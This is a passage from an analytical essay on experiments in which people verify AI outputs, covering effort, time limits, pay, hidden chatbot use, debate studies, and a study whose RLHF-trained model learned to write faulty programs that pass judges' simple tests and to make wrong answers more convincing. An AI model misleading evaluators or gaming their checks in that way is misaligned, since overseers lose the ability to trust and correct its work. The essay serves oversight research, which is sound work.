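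Of the reply's five authors, one works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, and the distinction between the three problems is useful. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a new study whose answer is "not yet". Two of the study's authors also work for Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in the study, called the analysis rigorous but warned that organised fraud by people is a broader problem.

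Litman likewise found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the money. For oversight experiments, the most worrying case may be a real person with a genuine account and a chatbot open in another window. Tracking identities and devices would not expose that person.

### What hidden chatbot use does to the results

Suppose judges get 65% of verdicts right when they work alone and 75% when they use an AI assistant the researchers provide. Suppose also that an outside chatbot gets 85% right, and that some judges in both groups secretly copy its verdict on every item.

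| Judges who copy the chatbot | Accuracy of the "unaided" group | Accuracy of the assisted group | Apparent benefit of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| 30% | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| 50% | 75% | 80% | 5 points |

Hidden chatbot use makes people look better at checking and the assistant look less useful. It can also make a bonus look effective. If an accuracy bonus increased the share of judges who copy the chatbot from 30% to 50%, the "unaided" group would improve by four points without checking anything more carefully. Its recorded time might also fall, so the researchers could conclude that the bonus had made checking better and faster.

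The results would be most misleading if the chatbot made the same mistakes as the AI under test. Judges could then be accurate overall while approving the errors that the experiment was meant to test their ability to find. Pooling several verdicts would also help less, because judges who had consulted the same chatbot would tend to be wrong about the same items.

Some older screening methods could now favor judges who use chatbots. Khan and colleagues collected their data between November 2023 and January 2024 and rated judges' explanations partly on the quality of the writing. A judge who let a current chatbot write the explanations would probably score well. The stories are also freely available online, so a chatbot with web access might find the full text that the judge was not supposed to see.

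Researchers can ask judges not to use chatbots, explain why it matters and block copying, but a judge can still photograph the screen with a phone. Researchers can also ask about chatbot use at the end and promise that an honest answer won't affect pay, although some people will still deny it. Watching judges work, in person or by video, is more reliable. It also costs more and limits the sample to people willing to be watched, who may work harder than usual because someone is watching.

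## Telling low effort from a real limit on verification

Accuracy figures alone can't show whether judges in an oversight experiment made too little effort or reached a real limit on verification. If judges get 65% of their verdicts right, people may be unable to verify this kind of AI output, or the judges may have had too little reason to try. If the researchers then add a bonus and accuracy stays at 65%, both explanations are still possible.

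### "Judges did badly, so people cannot verify this"

This inference needs five premises.

1. The score is close to the judges' true accuracy. If judges get 65 of 100 verdicts right, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to 74%.
2. The judges kept checking until more work would have added little. Ben, the invented judge who skims statistics answers, stops after one minute although he could reach 90% in four.
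3. They checked the right things. A judge can spend ten minutes testing an AI's reasoning when the error is in a quotation they never looked up.
4. They knew as much as the people who would do the job in practice, and had practised as much.
5. They had as much time and as good tools as those people would have. A time limit of 90 seconds can make a question unanswerable even if anyone could settle it in half an hour.

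Better pay helps only when judges stop early. If they run out of time instead, the researchers have measured a real limit, but only on what people can verify in that time.

### "A bonus did not help, so the limit is real"

A bonus can fail to change accuracy because it gives judges no good reason to check more. Like some of the bonuses described earlier, it may be too small, set a threshold that seems out of reach, or reward copying the AI or hurrying to the next item. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that some early studies found no effect of pay on quality because the payments differed too little, and note that the early studies used fairly easy tasks.

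Judges may also have been trying hard already. In that case the bonus adds no effort, so the experiment hasn't tested what more effort would do. Their accuracy may well be close to the limit of their ability, but showing that requires other evidence, such as a record of what they did.

If judges work harder, the extra work may not improve their judgments. Someone who doesn't know how to test a computer program can respond to a bonus by rereading the program five times. The people who transcribed accented speech for Ho and colleagues may have reached a real limit on their own ability, but someone who grew up with the accent might have had no trouble.

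The experiment may also have been too small to detect an improvement. The effect of the bonus for fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, for instance, could have been anywhere from a three-point drop in accuracy to an eight-point gain.

A bonus that raises accuracy is easier to interpret than one that doesn't, because it suggests that judges had been stopping early. But the new accuracy may not be their limit, since a larger bonus might raise it again.

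### Tests that separate the explanations

| Change to the experiment | What a rise in accuracy suggests | Why accuracy might not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more for correct verdicts | Judges had been holding back effort | The bonus was too small or badly designed, or judges needed more time or skill |
| Allow more time | The old limit had cut judges off | Judges didn't use the extra time |
| Train judges and show them their mistakes | Judges had lacked a good method | The training was too short or taught the wrong thing |
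| Hire experts | Judges had lacked knowledge | The evidence available couldn't settle the question |
| Use motivated judges with no special knowledge | Paid judges had been stopping early | Judges lacked knowledge, tools or time |

Comparison judges usually differ from the original judges in more than one way. A researcher who judges items from their own experiment may care more than a crowd worker, but also knows more about how the false answers were produced. If the researcher does better, either difference could be the reason. Training has a similar problem, because judges who attend a training session may try harder because they conclude that the researchers care about quality.

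Logs of what judges opened, searched for and clicked are useful alongside all of these tests. If a bonus doesn't change accuracy and judges opened no more sources than before, the bonus probably failed to change their behaviour. If accuracy stayed the same but they opened twice as many, the sources may not have helped, or the judges may not have known how to use them. Logs don't show whether a judge read an open page, but a judge who never opened the source can't have checked it.

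Changing only the time limit or only the bonus can hide an effect. Ana, the other invented judge, has never studied statistics and could reach only 71% after ten minutes. The table shows how she and Ben would score under two time limits, with and without a bonus large enough to make them use all the time that would help.

| Time limit and pay | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, no bonus | 70% | 70% |
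| 1 minute, large bonus | 70% | 70% |
| 10 minutes, no bonus | 70% | 70% |
| 10 minutes, large bonus | 71% | 90% |

The bonus doesn't help Ben if he has only a minute, and extra time doesn't help him if he has no reason to use it. Researchers who tried only one of these changes would find no effect and might mistake Ben for Ana. They would have to make both changes together to tell the two judges apart.

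### Curves of error against imposed time

Researchers can also estimate the whole time–accuracy curve by setting the time limits themselves. Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, did this for common crowd tasks such as labelling images and finding spelling errors. They gave each worker different time limits in random order, and the software disabled the answer box when time ran out. They plotted the share of wrong answers at each limit and fitted a smooth curve.

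The researchers reduced each curve to one number, the area under it, which they call the error–time area. The area is larger for tasks that take people longer to do well. They also calculated how long people need to check a task with 90% accuracy, which is the time at which the error rate falls to 10%. This can be quite different from the time people choose to spend. With no time limit, workers took 10.9 seconds to find a spelling error in a sentence, though they could do it well in 5.5.

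The area can be misleading for verification. Cheng and colleagues point out that a task difficult at every time limit will also have a small area, because the area measures how much extra time improves performance. Ana's curve hardly falls, so her task would look easy by this measure. Researchers studying oversight should therefore report the error rate at each limit as well as the area.

A second difficulty is that judges can stop before the time limit. If Ben always stops after a minute, his error rate will be the same at limits of two, five and ten minutes. His curve will flatten because he stops early, but it will look just like the curve of someone who has reached the limit of their ability. To avoid this, researchers can combine long limits with a strong bonus, or keep the answer buttons locked until the time is up. They would still need logs to see whether judges used the wait to check.

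For a task that pays 2 cents, Cheng and colleagues estimate that a curve with seven time limits and ten workers costs less than $5. A curve for checking AI answers would cost far more. Suppose researchers choose limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30 minutes, which add up to an hour, and want to measure accuracy at each limit to within five percentage points. If accuracy is around 70%, they need roughly 320 verdicts per limit. If judges use all the time they have, that is about 320 hours of judging, or $6,400 at $20 an hour, which many research teams can still afford.

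### Why slow judges may be less accurate

Most experiments already record how long each verdict took, so it is easier to check whether slower verdicts were more accurate. But judges take longer on hard items, and skilled judges work faster. Either fact can make extra time look useless or harmful even when it would help every judge.

In this invented example, another minute of checking would raise accuracy by three percentage points in every row.

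| Judge and item | Time taken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, easy item | 1 minute | 95% |
| Expert, hard item | 3 minutes | 80% |
| Novice, easy item | 3 minutes | 80% |
| Novice, hard item | 6 minutes | 60% |

A straight line fitted to these four points falls by about seven percentage points per minute, so a researcher who saw only the plot might advise judges to work faster.

Comparing verdicts by the same judge controls for skill but not for item difficulty, while comparing different judges on the same item controls for difficulty but not for skill. Even comparing the same judge's verdicts on equally hard items can mislead, because judges tend to stop once they feel sure, so their longest attempts are often the ones in which they found nothing convincing.

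Data from crowd work are consistent with this. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) confirms an earlier finding that very fast and very slow workers tend to be less accurate, and adds that the relation between time and quality varies by item. Ho and colleagues also caution that their comparison of time and quality doesn't establish cause and effect.

### Ninety seconds to judge a story

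Before the two-turn debate experiment described earlier, much the same team ran a simpler version, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The judges could read the question for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the story and any help provided with it. Everything but the question then disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to choose.

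Each judge worked in three conditions at different times, on different questions. In one, the judge saw only the story. In another, the judge also saw up to three short extracts supporting each answer, and in the third, a written argument for each answer as well as the extracts. The argument writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one, so they had good reason to make the wrong answers persuasive.

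Judges were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone, 72–74% with extracts and 68–72% with extracts and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Extracts helped, but adding arguments didn't help further. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that this set-up didn't help and don't rule out that debate could help elsewhere. A reader might conclude more broadly that people can't use arguments to check answers about a text they haven't read.

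The pay gives a reason to doubt that broader conclusion. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer. Parrish and colleagues chose a low base and a generous bonus to discourage guessing, and calculated that a judge with 65% accuracy who spent 90 seconds on each question would earn $16.40 an hour. But a judge with 70% accuracy who needed only 60 seconds would earn $25.80, while one who took 90 seconds would earn only $22 even with perfect accuracy.

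Judges could act on this only if they had more tasks to move on to. Many of them probably did, since some judges completed more than 50 tasks in a single condition while others completed fewer than ten.

Most judges finished early. The median time after the clock started was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with extracts and 57 with extracts and arguments. If the writers had used all their space, the arguments and extracts for one question would have come to about 370 words. Reading that many takes about a minute and a half at 238 words per minute, with no time left to look anything up in the story. Many arguments were presumably shorter, but judges who finished in 57 seconds must often have skimmed or skipped something.

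Judges who averaged more time per question were no more accurate. Each judge's average covers many questions, so differences in difficulty should largely cancel out, but differences in skill between judges remain. A fast reader who knows what to search for can finish early and be right, and could do even better by taking longer. So the lack of correlation isn't good evidence that extra time didn't help.

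### What the longer time limits tested

Parrish and colleagues also varied the time limit in a pilot with 55 separately screened judges. The limit started at 60 seconds. After several judges said they couldn't read all the arguments, the researchers raised it to 90 seconds and finally 120, for half of the questions at a time. Accuracy barely changed, and was if anything slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

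This would be good evidence that time wasn't the problem if the judges had used the extra time. They earned the same 15 and 40 cents as the main group, so the pay favoured answering early at every limit. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have rushed as much with 120 seconds as with 60, but they doubt it because they would have expected larger differences between workers. But even the most patient judge may not benefit from two minutes, since reading the story takes 15 to 30 minutes. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether ten minutes would help, or whether two minutes would help judges who had no reason to hurry.

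The later two-turn experiment gave judges up to five minutes for each judgment, and arguments still didn't clearly help. A shortage of time is therefore less likely to be the full explanation, though the judges, the pay and the debate format had also changed.

### Catch trials in the single-turn study

About one task in ten was a catch trial. Judges who had only the story could answer it by searching the text for a phrase. In the other conditions, the researchers paired the wrong answer with an extract or argument from a different question, so anyone who read it could see it didn't fit. Judges who got fewer than 60% right after at least five catch trials in a condition could do no more tasks. Only 6.2% of workers lost access this way, and the median score among those with at least five catch trials in a condition was 88.9%. Parrish and colleagues take this as a sign that most judges consistently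 made an honest effort.

The rule was lenient. A judge who answered by tossing a coin would pass the first test half the time, by getting at least three of the first five catch trials right. The researchers kept checking, which would catch more of these judges, but about 19% of all coin-tossers would still be working after ten catch trials.

Many judges may never have reached the first test. The released data cover about 1,470 questions, with three judges per question in each condition. Judges therefore averaged about 23 ordinary questions and two or three catch trials in each condition. This means the median of 88.9% describes the judges who answered the most questions, and the 6.2% includes only judges who stayed long enough to be tested and then failed.

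The busiest judges also gave a large share of the verdicts, and a score of 88.9% on the catch trials is far above what guessing would produce, so the trials are fairly good evidence against widespread random clicking. They are much weaker evidence against satisficing, because a judge can notice that an extract belongs to another question without working out which of two plausible extracts supports its answer.

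### Which explanations survive

Low reading ability is an unlikely explanation. Judges had to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly on a reading test with short passages, and 151 of the 400 people who took it failed to qualify. The experiment also collected more than 4,000 verdicts in each condition, so a small sample is an unlikely explanation too.

Early stopping is still a possible explanation, because the pay encouraged it and the median judge left at least 20 seconds unused. Even full effort might also have achieved little in 90 seconds. Both explanations can be true, since judges may have skipped work that would have gained them a few points and lacked the time for work that would have gained 20 points.

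Some judges may have spent their effort on the wrong material. In a survey of 91 of them, those who said they read the extracts were more accurate than those who didn't. Reading the arguments was not significantly associated with accuracy, and nearly a quarter of the judges had decided to ignore them. The survey can't show that reading the extracts caused the higher accuracy, because the answers are self-reported and careful people may be more likely to read extracts. But the result fits the main comparison, in which extracts raised accuracy and made judges faster.

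Judges who did well with the story alone also tended to do well with arguments (a correlation of 0.43). Parrish and colleagues suspect that some people are better at knowing what to search for. But the same correlation would appear if some judges consistently tried harder than others, so it can't show whether the difference comes from skill or effort.

The arguments may also have been the problem. Each writer argued without seeing the other side's case, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing argument, and paying judges more wouldn't fix that.

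Researchers could test how much early stopping mattered by rerunning the experiment with a fixed fee for a fixed set of questions, a larger bonus per correct answer, and randomly assigned time limits of 90 seconds or ten minutes. If accuracy rose only when judges had both the larger bonus and the longer limit, the original result would mostly reflect judges having too little time and too little incentive to use it.

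### Code debates with judges who cannot program

In an experiment at New York University, missing knowledge is a much more likely explanation for the judges' errors than low effort. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people with no programming experience had to choose which of two outputs a short program would produce. They first questioned AI models that argued for one or both outputs, and they could search the web. They had already worked on the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, so they were selected, experienced judges.

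| | Debate, first pilot | One-sided advice, first pilot | Debate, second pilot | One-sided advice, second pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average turns | 5.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Average searches | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The debaters were versions of GPT-4 in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second, which also used harder programs. The judges did well in both, so these pilots aren't an example of people failing to verify something. Their lack of knowledge showed in their searches. Several times, a judge searched for nothing but a variable name, which is rarely useful because programmers make these names up. The judge hadn't realised that they differ from the programming language's built-in words.

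A bonus might have led these judges to search more often, but they would have needed some basic training to search for the right thing. One reader of the write-up suggested that judges ask both AI models what to search for, which would be even cheaper. Testing that advice would help show how much of the problem was that judges didn't know what to search for.

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same program, which looks as if it converts a number into another base. The question was what it would output for the number 8 and base 3. The correct conversion is 22, which was one of the two options, but the program outputs 222 because it subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3. Anyone who can follow the program line by line will find the right answer in a minute or so. A judge who can't might look up how to convert 8 into base 3 and find good evidence for the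 wrong answer. The write-up doesn't say whether this happened, but extra effort could make this kind of error worse.

The judges succeeded largely by noticing contradictions and evasions. In one case, an AI model defended a wrong answer by appealing to the "metaphorical" meaning of the program, and the judge saw that the model had no real evidence. At least one judge worked through a program step by step. The researchers dropped the project because the models argued too badly for wrong answers and made too many mistakes on hard programs when defending right ones. They don't count the pilots as evidence against debate. Nor does the high accuracy show that non-programmers could catch a model that argued more skilfully for wrong answers. With so few verdicts, eight correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the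 same five people judged the same four questions.

### Evaluators misled by trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to ruling out low effort. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers tested whether it also teaches a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. They had people judge answers from a model before and after this training, without telling them which was which.

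For questions about stories, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, many of whom were teachers, writers or editors. They removed ten after a training round, mostly for low accuracy or for blindly agreeing with the model. The remaining 35 had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For computer programs, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computing or electronics, and kept ten, removing people who had cheated or been very careless. These judges had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs.

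| Task | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Computer programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training made the answers more persuasive but barely more correct, perhaps because judges put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. To test this, Wen and colleagues compared judges' effort on the two models. Judges used the full three minutes on the story questions for both models. On the programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's work and 540 on the original's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and those tests were more varied.

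These checks are good evidence that a drop in effort didn't cause the increase in errors. The number of tests judges wrote is especially useful because, unlike recorded minutes, it can't go up while a judge is doing something else. The 18 extra seconds are weaker evidence for Wen and colleagues' claim that judges tried harder, because the trained model's programs were more tangled and would have taken longer to check with the same care.

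The checks are weaker evidence about whether the judges had reached the limit of what people can do. Because the judges used all three minutes on stories, early stopping probably doesn't explain their high error rates there, but it also suggests that the time limit cut them off. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, and at an ordinary reading speed a judge could read less than a fifth of that in three minutes. The error rates are evidence about hurried evaluation, which is how people often rate AI answers in practice, but not about what the same judges could do in half an hour.

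The pay doesn't explain why judges used all their time. A judge who guessed after one minute would have earned $135 an hour if there had always been another question, while a judge who took three minutes and was always right would have earned $60. Either there were too few questions for judges to earn more by rushing, or these judges cared about more than their hourly earnings.

The payment scheme for judging programs supports the same conclusion. Judges who said they were completely sure earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who said they were 75% sure earned $4 or $2, and those who chose "unsure" earned $2. A judge with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for choosing "unsure". Judges would have earned the most on average by always claiming certainty, yet when the trained model misled them, they mostly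 said 75%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a proper scoring rule, since they wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure". The gap of up to $8 between a right and a wrong verdict was large for such experiments, which makes it harder to blame the errors on small stakes.

### More tests of the wrong kind

Wen and colleagues' records of judges' behavior suggest a better explanation for the errors on programs. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and didn't try large or complicated inputs. Based on this habit, the researchers rewarded the model during training whenever its program passed the two easiest tests available for a problem. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. In the main experiment, some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests a judge had written, while the original model's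 wrong programs typically failed the first.

In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The judge still approved the trained model's program and rejected the original's. The original's program was divided into clear parts, so its mistake was easy to see. The trained model's program was so hard to follow that the judge had to rely on tests, and it passed every test the judge used.

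A larger bonus might have led judges to write six simple tests instead of three, but the program would probably have passed those too. They would have done better to try unusual cases, such as very large numbers and empty lists. Their failure to do so was a matter of skill and method, even though all ten were experienced programmers. Wen and colleagues didn't try training judges in better methods or giving them more time, and either might have removed most of the errors.

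Researchers also dispute how the models came to be misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's published code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The automated rater that rewarded the model's answers was never given the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the rater the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately.

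The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes AI models misleading. It weakens the evidence about judges much less, because they saw the story and were still more likely to accept the trained model's wrong answers, regardless of how the model had learned to write them. To find out why, researchers could show the same answers and programs to new judges with a randomly assigned limit of three or 30 minutes. They could also teach half of the programmers to test unusual inputs, and vary the bonus separately.
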